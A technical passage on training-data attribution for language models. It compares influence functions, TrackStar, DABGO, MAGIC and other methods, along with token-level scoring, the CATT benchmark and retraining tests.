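The program applies the curvature correction only once per completion, to compute (G + λI)⁻¹∇f. It then takes the inner product of the result with the gradient of each training document. This order is a large part of why influence functions take less computation than retraining. But computing a gradient for every pretraining document costs about as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars for 2023 models. They tried two ways to reduce this cost.

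The first was to filter the data by word overlap. For each completion, they ranked the training sequences with a variant of BM25 and computed gradients for only the top 10,000. This takes little compute, but it discards passages that influence the completion without sharing its vocabulary, such as those that shared only a theme with the shutdown reply. It also makes completions harder to compare, since their influential passages may differ only because the filter supplied different candidates.

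The second was to process many completions together. A training document's gradient does not depend on the completion, so a program can compute it once, score it against every completion in the batch and then discard it. But each completion's corrected gradient is as large as the part of the model under study, so Grosse and colleagues stored each gradient matrix as a rank-32 approximation, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, this takes about a hundredth of the space. The scores hardly changed, and hundreds of completions fitted in memory at once.

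Batching removes the word filter's bias, but a completion that arrives after the search has finished requires another pass over the training data.

### TrackStar and its index

TrackStar avoids repeated passes by storing a compressed gradient for every training document. Chang and colleagues process documents and completions the same way. For either kind of text z, with loss L, they compute a compressed gradient in three steps and then scale it to unit length.

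$$u(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad I(d) = \frac{u(d)}{\lVert u(d)\rVert} \cdot \frac{u(y \mid x)}{\lVert u(y \mid x)\rVert}$$

The first step, the optimiser correction, divides the gradient by the square root of V, an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient that optimisers such as Adafactor and Adam already keep during training. Without it, parameters with much larger gradients than others would dominate the inner product. The division is a simple curvature correction that treats every parameter separately. Chang and colleagues apply it before compression, because compression mixes the parameters that have large gradients with all the others.

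The second step, P, is a random projection that replaces billions of numbers with tens of thousands of random combinations, approximately preserving inner products. For the model with 8 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues grouped every four consecutive layers into a block and separated the attention weights from the MLP weights, which gave 16 groups. They multiplied each group's gradient matrix W by a random matrix on each side to get a 64 by 64 matrix.

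$$W \;\longrightarrow\; P_0\, W\, P_1^{\top}$$

Each document has sixteen tables of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 in all. All the parameters except the token embeddings contribute to them, whereas the EK-FAC study covered only the MLP layers.

The third step corrects for the curvature that remains after compression. The usual correction matrix is the average, over training documents, of the outer product of each document's compressed gradient with itself. With this matrix alone, many of the highest-ranked documents resembled the questions' template rather than the particular fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix, computed from the questions.

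$$R = \mu R_{\text{questions}} + (1-\mu) R_{\text{training}}$$

A direction that all the questions share, such as their common wording, has a large value in the questions' matrix, so the correction gives it less weight. The researchers set μ to 0.9 for Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, so that the correction reduced roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 question components. Using only the questions' matrix would give too much weight to directions rare among the questions, and with few questions the matrix might have no inverse.

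This step needs a set of similar questions, which someone explaining a single generated paragraph doesn't have. For additional tasks such as story summaries, Chang and colleagues used the training matrix alone.

The last step is to scale each gradient to unit length. Without this step, a long or unusual document can have such a large gradient that it scores highly for almost any completion. The scaled gradients differ only in direction, so every score lies between −1 and 1. In the two-parameter example, splitting the curvature correction equally between the two gradients and then normalising them gives document A a score of 0.57 and document B a score of almost 1.

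The normalised score no longer estimates a change in log-likelihood. A document with a score of 0.3 is better aligned with the completion than one with a score of 0.1, but its effect on the completion's probability may not be three times as large, and may even be smaller. Still, normalisation improved the ranking more than any other step. Without any correction, one training step on a top-ranked sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.35 percentage points on average. Normalisation alone increased this to 0.65, and the complete method increased it to 0.90.

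For the 365 million passages of C4, the index holds nearly 24 trillion numbers, or about 150 for each token of training text, and takes up 87 terabytes. Explaining a new completion requires one more gradient and a search through the index, with no new pass over the training data. The compression loses information. For models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, the results had almost stopped improving at 65,536 numbers per document. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were still improving, but Chang and colleagues did not have the memory for a larger index.

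### Starting from the generated text

DABGO, a method from Berdoz and colleagues, trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on each training document. This avoids computing a gradient for each document.

This works because the influence formula is symmetric. If a program changes the model's parameters by a small step of size η that raises the text's log-likelihood, corrected by a curvature matrix F, the log-likelihood of a training document d changes by approximately the following amount.

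$$\Delta \log p(d) \approx \eta\, \nabla \log p(d)^{\top} F^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side stays the same if we exchange d and the generated text, so to first order, the effect of the text on the document equals the effect of the document on the text. Berdoz and colleagues took the general idea from earlier work, which calls it the mirrored influence hypothesis. The equality follows from the formula for a single small step, but they take ten steps in each direction, so it remains an assumption for DABGO.

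Their curvature matrix is diagonal and computed from squared gradients on the training data. It limits changes to parameters that many training documents depend on. The score is the absolute difference between the document's losses ℓ in the two copies.

$$I(d) = \left|\,\ell(d;\theta_{\text{towards}}) - \ell(d;\theta_{\text{away}})\,\right|$$

Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a document that made the text less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. Keeping the sign, which the two losses already provide, would be better for finding sources.

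Berdoz and colleagues trained two GPT-2-type models, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. They generated texts with each model and ran a version of the tail-patch test that takes one training step on the k highest-ranked passages together. The table shows the average absolute change in the text's likelihood, as a percentage of its original value. Gecko is a search method that compares text embeddings.

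| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 5 | Wikipedia, k = 20 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 5 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.2 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 177.7 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 258.6 | 470.7 |

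DABGO did best in most columns, but BM25 found the most effective Wikipedia passage, and Gecko did best on literature for one, three and seven passages. The literature figures are noisy, since even random passages changed the likelihood by more than 40 per cent. TrackStar's poor results come from a version without the questions' matrix and differ from its results in the larger study by Chang and colleagues.

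Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model wrote a sentence containing the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". DABGO's top-ranked passage was an outline of Roman history with exactly that phrase, while TrackStar's was a list of rulers in the British Isles. For a battlefield scene, the top-ranked passages from both DABGO and Gecko came from the novel that had supplied the prompt.

Berdoz and colleagues also removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages and retrained the literature model from scratch. The loss on the generated text rose more when DABGO ranked the passages than when BM25, Gecko or TrackStar did. This is better evidence than the tail-patch scores, because tail-patching resembles DABGO's own procedure, but it covers only four texts.

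Most of the useful information came from the copy trained away from the text. With three passages, that copy alone gave a tail-patch score of 83.4 per cent on Wikipedia, compared with 22.5 for the copy trained towards the text and 101.2 for both. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that the two directions capture complementary information. Using both may also help because subtracting the results of two opposite steps cancels part of the error from the curvature of the loss.

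The main drawback is that every generated text requires its own pair of models and two passes over the training corpus. The passes compute only losses, which take less computation than gradients, but their results cannot be reused for the next text. Berdoz and colleagues consider this impractical for models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Following the training run

All the methods so far use the finished model. A document's gradient shrinks once the model has learned it, so methods that follow the training run use the gradient from when the document was in the batch.

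For plain gradient descent with step size η, the exact effect of a document's weight w on the target is a sum over the training steps that used the document.

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_d} = \sum_{t\,:\,d \in \text{batch } t} \eta\; g_{t+1}^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(d;\theta_t), \qquad g_t = (I - \eta H_t)\, g_{t+1}$$

The calculation starts with g, the gradient of f at the end of training, and works backwards. At each step, it scores the documents in that batch and then uses the batch's curvature H_t to compute g for the previous step. In the example with curvatures of 10 and 1 and a step size of 0.05, each step back multiplies the first component of g by 0.5 and the second by 0.95. After ten more training steps, 0.1 per cent of a document's effect on the first parameter remains, and 60 per cent of its effect on the second.

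The inverse curvature in the influence function comes from the same process. If every step included a document and its gradient stayed constant, the document's effects on a parameter with curvature h would add up to 1/h times that gradient.

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\eta h)^k = \frac{1}{h}$$

The influence function is thus a shortcut for a long, steady training run. It becomes less reliable when gradients and curvature change during training.

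*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative without this shortcut and accounts for the internal state of optimisers such as Adam. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which has been applied to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Storing every state of the training run would take too much space, so the algorithm saves selected states and recomputes the ones in between.

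Explaining one text this way takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each further text takes the same amount again. This is feasible for a short fine-tuning run but not for pretraining a large model. MAGIC also requires the same random choices each time the model is trained, and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights of documents, which many standard procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps are enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the method then cannot measure the influence of data from those first steps.

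*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to explain many texts. Because differentiation is linear, one backward run can start from a weighted sum of several texts' gradients and return the same weighted sum of their scores. The method uses B such runs for k texts, where B is smaller than k, and approximates each text's scores by a combination of the B results. Finding the right combination requires one forward pass of derivatives through training for each backward run.

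Chen and colleagues offer two ways of choosing the weights. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores, which favours texts with large scores, while SPELL treats texts equally and is designed to predict the effects of removing data. Both should save the most when many texts depend on similar training data. The researchers tested both methods on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters, so the savings for large language models are unknown.

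SOURCE is a compromise between MAGIC and the influence function. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. It therefore needs a handful of saved checkpoints and a curvature approximation for each, but it doesn't need to reverse the training run step by step.

### Bayesian influence functions

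Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting a curvature matrix. They replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution over parameters, in which settings with a lower training loss are more probable. Increasing a document's weight shifts this distribution, and the resulting change in the average of f is a covariance.

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_d} = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\log p(y \mid x;\theta),\; \log p(d;\theta)\big)$$

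In practice, a program draws many sets of parameters near the trained ones, usually by adding noise to further training steps. For each draw, it computes the log-likelihood of the completion and of each training document. If the draws that make "George Washington." more likely also tend to do the same for the Thanksgiving passage, the passage gets a positive score. When the loss is a simple bowl around a minimum and the log-likelihoods are nearly linear there, their covariance across draws is the ordinary influence function up to a constant.

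The method computes no gradients for individual documents, but a hundred draws require a hundred passes over the candidate documents. A researcher who keeps the draws can reuse the results of those passes for later completions. The estimates are also noisy, and halving the random error takes four times as many draws. The noise matters for pretraining, where a single document usually has a tiny effect.

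### Software and the choice of method

Until recently, anyone who wanted to try several of these methods had to write much of the code. Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, now includes EK-FAC and the first public implementations of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. It can store gradients on disk for later searches, or score documents as it reads them and store only the scores. Quirke and colleagues also added a way of saving training states for MAGIC that uses more disk space but less computation. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the run, without the original method's logarithmic factor.

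The Bergson library also handles behaviours that have no fixed text to explain. The user generates several replies to a prompt and has another model rate how strongly each shows the behaviour. Bergson then combines the replies' gradients according to their ratings. This is a practical way to average over different wordings, but the result depends on the rating model.

On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues ran plain gradient products on a model with 72 billion parameters and EK-FAC on one with 14 billion. Kronfluence, an older EK-FAC library, reached 32 billion parameters with plain gradient products and 14 billion with EK-FAC.

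Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used their library, *dattri-LLM*, to run plain gradient products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. The library can store a layer's gradient either as a full matrix or as the activations and output gradients that produce it. For a passage of 512 tokens and a layer of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, the second form takes less than a sixth of the space. However, comparing two gradients in this form requires comparing every token in one passage with every token in the other, which is slow for long passages. The library estimates the resources each form would need for each layer and uses the one that needs less.

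On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second as the fastest competing library. Part of its lead over Bergson and Kronfluence on K-FAC and EK-FAC comes from compression, since those two libraries used full-sized curvature matrices in the comparison. dattri-LLM can also collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to the training loop, which makes them easier to record during training.

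The methods differ most in how their costs grow with the number of texts.

| Method | Work for each new text | Main requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | A gradient for every candidate document, shared by all texts in a batch | Curvature data several times the size of the layers |
| TrackStar | One gradient and a search of the index | Large index, and no estimate of the size of an effect |
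| DABGO | Twenty training steps and two loss passes over the corpus | Nothing reusable for the next text |
| SOURCE | Gradients at several checkpoints | Checkpoints from the training run |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training | Smooth and exactly repeatable training |
| Bayesian influence function | The text's likelihood for every saved draw | Many passes over the documents beforehand |

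Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to MAGIC that the user has enough compute to run. In their test on a fine-tuned GPT-2, the correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing data was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Other methods may get close to MAGIC's accuracy with less compute. In a test by Liu and colleagues, also on GPT-2, AdamW-influence, which follows the training run and accounts for the AdamW optimiser, scored 0.845 against 0.833 for MAGIC and took less time. That training run had only 16 steps, so the test doesn't show how the two compare over a long run.

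MAGIC is the best choice for explaining a few replies from a fine-tuned model of moderate size if the training run is repeatable. SOURCE is an alternative if only some checkpoints are available. Neither works for pretraining if the developer released only the model's final parameters. If the pretraining data is available, EK-FAC suits a fixed set of completions that can be processed together, especially when the size of the effect matters. TrackStar is better for a service that constantly receives new questions, because it builds its index once and reuses it for each question. DABGO is worth trying on a small corpus, particularly for questions about style, where matching words helps little.

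## Token scores and document length in the training data

A training document receives a single score, but it can contain thousands of tokens, and often only a few are related to the completion. How a method combines the tokens into that score can determine which documents rank highest.

### How a score divides among tokens

The log-likelihood of a training document d is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is a sum as well. The influence score therefore splits into one term per token.

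$$I(d) = \sum_{t} \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \log p(d_t \mid d_{<t};\theta)$$

Each term in a document's score estimates how learning to predict one token would change the target quantity f. Computing the terms separately takes one backward pass per token, so researchers often split the gradient by position instead. One backward pass supplies the activations a and output gradients s whose products make up the gradient of each layer ℓ. If q is the layer's part of ∇f, the score is a sum over layers and positions.

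$$I(d) \approx \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} q_{\ell}^{\top} H_{\ell}^{-1}\, \mathrm{vec}\!\left(s_{\ell,t}\, a_{\ell,t}^{\top}\right)$$

The model predicts the next token at each position, so a high score appears on the token before the one being predicted. For example, if the words "President George Washington" matter because the model learns to predict "George", the high score appears on "President".

A token's share of the score does not measure the effect of deleting that token. The activations at its position carry information from earlier tokens, and the gradient at the layer's output carries information from later predictions. If a model gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop could receive much of the score, even though deleting it would hardly change what the model learns. Yu and colleagues give the same warning about their own token scores. The scores are more useful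 for finding the relevant part of a long document than for judging single words.

### How length affects the ranking

Suppose a document has 100 tokens whose gradients each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a length of about 10, and their mean has a length of about 0.1. Summing token gradients therefore tends to give long documents large scores, and averaging them favours short documents.

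Chang and colleagues add up the token scores. Without unit normalisation, they often retrieved long, irrelevant passages from C4, where a passage can have 2,048 tokens. Normalisation raised their mean reciprocal rank on C4 from 0.003 to 0.252. On single sentences from Wikipedia, it raised the rank only from 0.064 to 0.266. The two comparisons differ in more than length, since C4 is also larger and more varied, and the C4 runs included the optimiser correction.

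*LESS* (2024) reports the opposite bias for gradients averaged over a completion's tokens. In instruction-tuning data, longer completions had smaller gradients, so unnormalized gradient dot products selected much shorter examples. This is probably because the unrelated parts of the token gradients partly cancel in the average, though less completely than independent noise would, since the tokens of a text depend on one another.

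Unit normalisation removes the advantage of a large gradient, but repetition can still raise a passage's score. Suppose each statement in a passage has a gradient with a component of 0.1 along the completion's gradient and an unrelated component of length 1. For n statements, the relevant components add up to 0.1n, while the unrelated ones add up to a length of only about √n.

$$\cos = \frac{0.1\,n}{\sqrt{(0.1\,n)^2 + n}}$$

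One such statement has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the completion, and a hundred together have a similarity of 0.71. A long passage of loosely relevant remarks can therefore outrank a short, clear statement of the fact. A hundred exact copies of one statement would still have a similarity of 0.10, because their unrelated components would all point the same way.

Chang and colleagues still found some long or repetitive passages near the top of the rankings after normalisation. When they asked where Cadillac was formed, the highest-ranked passage announced a podcast about comics and the film *Happy Gilmore*. They suspect that weak matches added up over the passage, and that better documents scored low because the model had already learned them.

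Repetitive text can also have unusually large gradients during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training open language models, describes long repeated sequences in many of the batches where the gradient spiked. Spikes became rarer after the developers removed documents in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row. However, a sequence that coincided with a spike in a larger model did not always do so in a smaller model or after the developers reshuffled the data.

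Normalisation can favour very short documents, such as the fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found among their top-ranked sentences for facts. Cutting the corpus into passages of equal length, as Engstrom and colleagues did, removes the differences in length, but one relevant sentence is still scored together with hundreds of irrelevant words in its passage.

### A benchmark with invented facts

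Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to study what makes the source of a fact hard to find. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's layers and leaves the original weights unchanged.

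In the function task, each invented function always returns the same invented value. Another language model wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in seven styles such as a tutorial, a unit test and a cheat sheet. The test prompts took the form "The output of f2(67) is", and none of these documents used that wording or the same range of inputs.

The routing task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a rule might send suitcases with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other suitcases to the Cedar queue, whatever their other properties. A test prompt then uses the word "valise", which does not appear in the training documents, and describes a valise with a new combination of properties.

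Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In one version of the function task, they also added a look-alike for every document, a single line in the form of the test prompt with the same answer but about a different function. They measured recall, which is the share of the N documents teaching a fact that rank in the top N. The table gives the results for 50 facts in the function task.

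| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 1 document, with look-alikes | 50 documents, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient products | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, larger projection | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents rose. Much of this fall seems to come from compression, because recall stayed at 0.51 when Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of the usual 4,000. The TrackStar version they tested lacked the optimiser correction and the questions' matrix, so its results are weak evidence about the full method. In the routing task, no gradient method scored above 0.32. BM25 found nearly all the right documents in both tasks, so the documents'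 wording was enough to identify them.

The experiment changes one property of the data at a time, but the amount of training per document changes with it. Each model trained for about 1,000 steps, or 2,000 with look-alikes. The model trained on each document 200 times when there was one document per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50. The fall in recall may therefore reflect fewer repetitions of each document as well as more documents per fact.

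The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 as the number of facts rose from 50 to 100.

### Keeping the strongest tokens and changing their gradients

Yu and colleagues tried two changes that work with most gradient methods. They averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document and replaced the training tokens' log-likelihood gradients with log-odds gradients, which do not shrink as a token's probability approaches one. Recall for plain gradient products rose from 0.01 to 1.00 on one model, with 50 documents per fact and look-alikes.

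| Gradient of the training tokens | Average of all tokens | Average of the ten highest |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all tasks. Yu and colleagues call the original problem dilution, in which a few informative tokens are lost among many irrelevant ones. A comparison with the sum of all token scores shows that document length accounts for much of the problem. The following figures are averages over the different numbers of documents per fact, again with look-alikes.

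| Method and gradient | Average of all tokens | Sum of all tokens | Average of the ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain products, log-likelihood | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Plain products, log-odds | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| EK-FAC, log-likelihood | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A look-alike has about 12 tokens and an ordinary document about 240, so averaging the token scores gives each token in a look-alike about 20 times the weight of a token in an ordinary document. Summing the scores removes this advantage. Without look-alikes, the documents were of similar length, and log-odds alone raised the recall of plain products from 0.07 to 0.99.

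TrackStar's recall stayed at 0.13 with look-alikes, even with both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not check, that the cause is its unit normalisation, which still gives extra weight to short documents after token selection. Multiplying by TRAK's correction factor, one minus the document's average token probability, did even more harm, reducing every method's recall to 0.02 or less. The factor was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the look-alikes, which the models had learned poorly, and below 0.01 for the documents they had memorised.

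The changes also moved the highest scores to different words. In one routing document, the names of objects scored highest with log-likelihood gradients, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds, the words naming the right queue scored highest, and the document ranked 12th.

The gain must come from the gradients of the training documents. Every answer in CATT is a single token, so using log-odds for the answer as well cannot change the ranking. Yu and colleagues used log-odds for the answers in all their comparisons.

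### Why gradients that training did not use might work better

This result is puzzling because Yu and colleagues trained the models with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. For a token with a probability of 0.999, the gradient used in training is a thousandth of the log-odds gradient. Another training step on that token would barely change the model. The tiny score that a plain gradient product gives the token is therefore correct as a measure of that step's effect, but the search for sources is about what the model learned earlier.

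One explanation is saturation, meaning a document's gradient shrinks as the model learns the document. For example, a token's probability might be 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 in four successive passes over a document.

| Pass | Probability before the step | Weight of the log-odds gradient in the training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

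The weights add up to 1.591. At the last value, a score computed from the log-likelihood uses a weight of 0.001, while one computed from the log-odds uses a weight of 1, which is much closer to the total. If the gradient's direction changes little during training, the log-odds score may therefore better reflect what the model learned from the token. Chang and colleagues suspect a similar effect for very common facts, such as Munich being in Germany, which a model learns early in pretraining.

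The curvature correction may restore some of the weight that well-learned tokens lose because their gradients are small. The loss is nearly flat along parameter directions that affect only these tokens, so dividing by the curvature makes their gradients larger. This could help explain why EK-FAC did better than plain products before Yu and colleagues changed anything else.

If saturation were the main cause, methods that follow the training run should depend less on log-odds. The evidence is mixed. Without look-alikes, TracIn reached an average recall of 0.21 and SOURCE 0.23, against 0.07 for plain products on the finished model. With log-odds, both methods reached 1.00. However, the researchers saved only eight checkpoints, the first after about 125 steps. With one document per fact, the model had by then seen every document 25 times, and most of the learning may have been over. MAGIC, which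 follows every step, would be a better test.

Another possibility is that log-odds finds documents that state the fact but doesn't measure their influence any better. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one leaves 49, so a document can count as a correct source in CATT and have almost no effect of its own. Giving more weight to the words that state the answer would raise recall whether or not it improved the measurement of influence.

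Log-odds gradients without a correction for each token had failed in Chang and colleagues' test on a pretrained model. The results plausibly differ because the models gave high probability to different kinds of token. After many passes over a small set of documents, these tokens include the invented facts, whereas in ordinary web text they are more often the ends of common phrases and the second halves of names. Log-odds gives more weight to high-probability tokens of either kind, so it should help most with documents that a model has nearly memorised.

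### Removing the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues tested whether the documents affected the model's answers on FTRACE-TREX, a collection of facts and sentences from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million fill-in-the-gap examples. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples for these facts, and retrained from the pretrained model with eight random seeds. Models retrained on all the examples answered 86 per cent of the 50 corresponding questions correctly on average. The table shows how far accuracy fell below this control, in percentage points.

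| Method | Original gradients | Log-odds gradients | Log-odds, ten highest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | Not available |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Plain gradient products | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Using log-odds made a large difference for every method, while selecting tokens hardly mattered. For TRAK, the only change was leaving out the correction factor, since the method already used log-odds gradients. These drops are good evidence that log-odds can find data the model depends on, and that the gains in CATT do not come only from matching the answer's words better. The model had made about five passes over the data, so the result is also consistent with saturation.

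Many of the removed examples did not state the facts. EK-FAC's best ranking included only 28 per cent of the examples annotated as stating them, and removing all the annotated examples lowered accuracy by 9 points. Removing the top-ranked examples also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, by 15 points when EK-FAC used log-odds over all tokens and by 11 points with its original version. Accuracy on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points. Some of the highest-ranked examples probably taught the model what kind of answer to give, such as a country or an occupation.

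### Tokens with large gradients in tests on private data

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, had already argued that existing methods give too much weight to tokens with large gradients. They wanted to find the training text from which a model had learned someone's personal details. The existing methods tended to return texts containing a few tokens with very large gradients as the top results, whatever the question.

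Their solution, an adjusted influence function, divides each token's gradient by its length before adding the gradients up, then normalises the sum.

$$S(d) = \nabla f^{\top}\, u\!\left(\sum_t u\big(\nabla \log p(d_t \mid d_{<t};\theta)\big)\right), \qquad u(v) = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The tests used two datasets of biographies of invented people. In one, a biography states a person's date of birth, email address, phone number and address, and the model must repeat one of these. In the other, the model must infer the answer. For example, a biography might say that someone was born on New Year's Day, and the correct answer is 01/01. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for which each method ranked that person's biography first.

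| Method | GPT-2, details stated | GPT-2, inference needed | Qwen1.5, details stated | Qwen1.5, inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient products | 5.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradients normalised per document | 12.2 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| EK-FAC | 9.3 | 15.7 | 25.9 | 10.0 |
| Gradients normalised per token | 94.1 | 47.1 | 68.1 | 11.2 |
| Normalised per token, then per document | 95.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 13.3 |

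The GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion parameters and the Qwen1.5 model has 1.8 billion. Normalising each token helped greatly when the biographies stated the details, but normalising whole documents helped little. The gain from normalising each token was much smaller when Qwen1.5 had to infer the details.

Liu and Yang also removed biographies one at a time and retrained a smaller Qwen model. Removing the right person's biography always had the largest effect on a correct answer when the biographies stated the details, but only 13 per cent of the time when the model had to infer them. In the dataset that requires inference, a method that ranks the right biography first has therefore found the text that supports the answer, but often not the text with the most influence.

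The evidence that large gradients exaggerate influence is more limited. Liu and Yang removed 100 individual tokens in separate retraining runs and found that some with large gradients had almost no effect on the parameters. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the error of the influence estimates grew in proportion to the gradient's length. Such an error doesn't grow relative to the gradient's length, but for a very large gradient it can exceed the right document's score.

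Liu and Yang think tokens with large gradients get too much weight, while Yu and colleagues think confidently predicted tokens get too little. The two views lead to nearly the same correction, since only the relative weights of tokens affect the ranking. A token's log-likelihood and log-odds gradients differ only in size, so normalising either gives the same result. Normalising each token's gradient also removes other differences in size. On a Chinese text corpus, the largest gradients came mainly from the first tokens of a passage. When the text to be traced started later in the passage, the other methods became less accurate, but the adjusted method did not.

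Liu and Yang trained their models on the invented biographies for up to 50 passes. As with CATT, the models had largely memorised the documents, so giving confident tokens more weight may not work as well on a corpus that a model has seen once or twice.

### From single answers to generated text

CATT covers only single-token answers and models fine-tuned on one task. The fine-tuning also damaged the models. On a general test of knowledge and reasoning, the three that Yu and colleagues checked scored 20 to 34 per cent, while the original model scored 50 per cent. In a generated paragraph, different words may depend on different parts of the same training document. Keeping only the document's ten highest token scores might therefore explain one phrase but discard the evidence for the rest of the paragraph. A researcher could score each claim separately, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

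Researchers also have to choose how many tokens to keep. Ten worked well in the function task, but the routing task needed more, and keeping too many brought back the original problem. Yu and colleagues could compare token counts because they knew which documents were correct. Without that knowledge, a researcher can check whether the top documents stay the same across several token counts, though a stable ranking may still be wrong.

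Token selection is also hard to combine with a stored index, because the highest-scoring tokens depend on the completion. C4 has about 440 tokens per passage, so storing a compressed gradient for every token would increase TrackStar's index from 87 terabytes to about 38 petabytes. Log-odds gradients and token normalisation avoid this problem, because a program can apply either one before summing the token gradients and still store one gradient per document.

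## Testing whether the scores predict a change in likelihood

Researchers can test a ranking by changing the training data, training the model again and measuring how the completion's log-likelihood changes. This is a more direct test than checking whether the ranking finds the passage that states an answer.

The researcher must compute the log-likelihood of the original completion, given the original prompt, under the retrained model's parameters, and not let the retrained model write a new completion. Suppose the original model gave "George Washington." a log-likelihood of −1.255, and the retrained model writes "General Washington." with a log-likelihood of −1.100. The difference of 0.155 is between two different texts, so it does not show whether "George Washington." became more or less likely.

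The training settings must stay the same too. Removing documents shortens each pass over the data, so the researcher can keep either the number of passes or the number of steps fixed, but not both. This choice can affect the result, so it must be the same in any comparison run, such as one trained without some randomly chosen documents.

### Leaving out one document

In a leave-one-out test, the researcher picks documents from the whole range of scores. For each one, the researcher retrains the model on all the training data except that document and measures the completion's log-likelihood. For N training documents, the influence function predicts that removing document d lowers the log-likelihood by about I(d)/N. The researcher then correlates the predicted changes with the measured ones. According to the survey by Deng and colleagues, researchers normally use the Pearson correlation, which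 is high when the points lie close to a straight line.

The test cannot detect documents that matter only together, such as two copies of the same biography. Testing every document would also take N training runs. Some researchers therefore compare a fast approximation with a more exact calculation of the influence function. DataInf, one such approximation mentioned in the survey, averages the inverses of many small curvature matrices, one per training example, instead of inverting their average. Close agreement shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that the influence function predicts what happens after retraining.

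### When the random seed matters more than the document

A random seed determines all the random choices in a training run. Suppose a researcher trains n models with the document and n without it, and let σ be the standard deviation of the completion's log-likelihood across seeds. The difference between the two groups' average log-likelihoods has the following standard error.

$$\text{standard error} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

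In the earlier example, removing the Thanksgiving passage lowered the log-likelihood by 0.007. If σ is 0.05, n must be about 408 for the effect to be twice its standard error, so testing this one passage would take 816 training runs.

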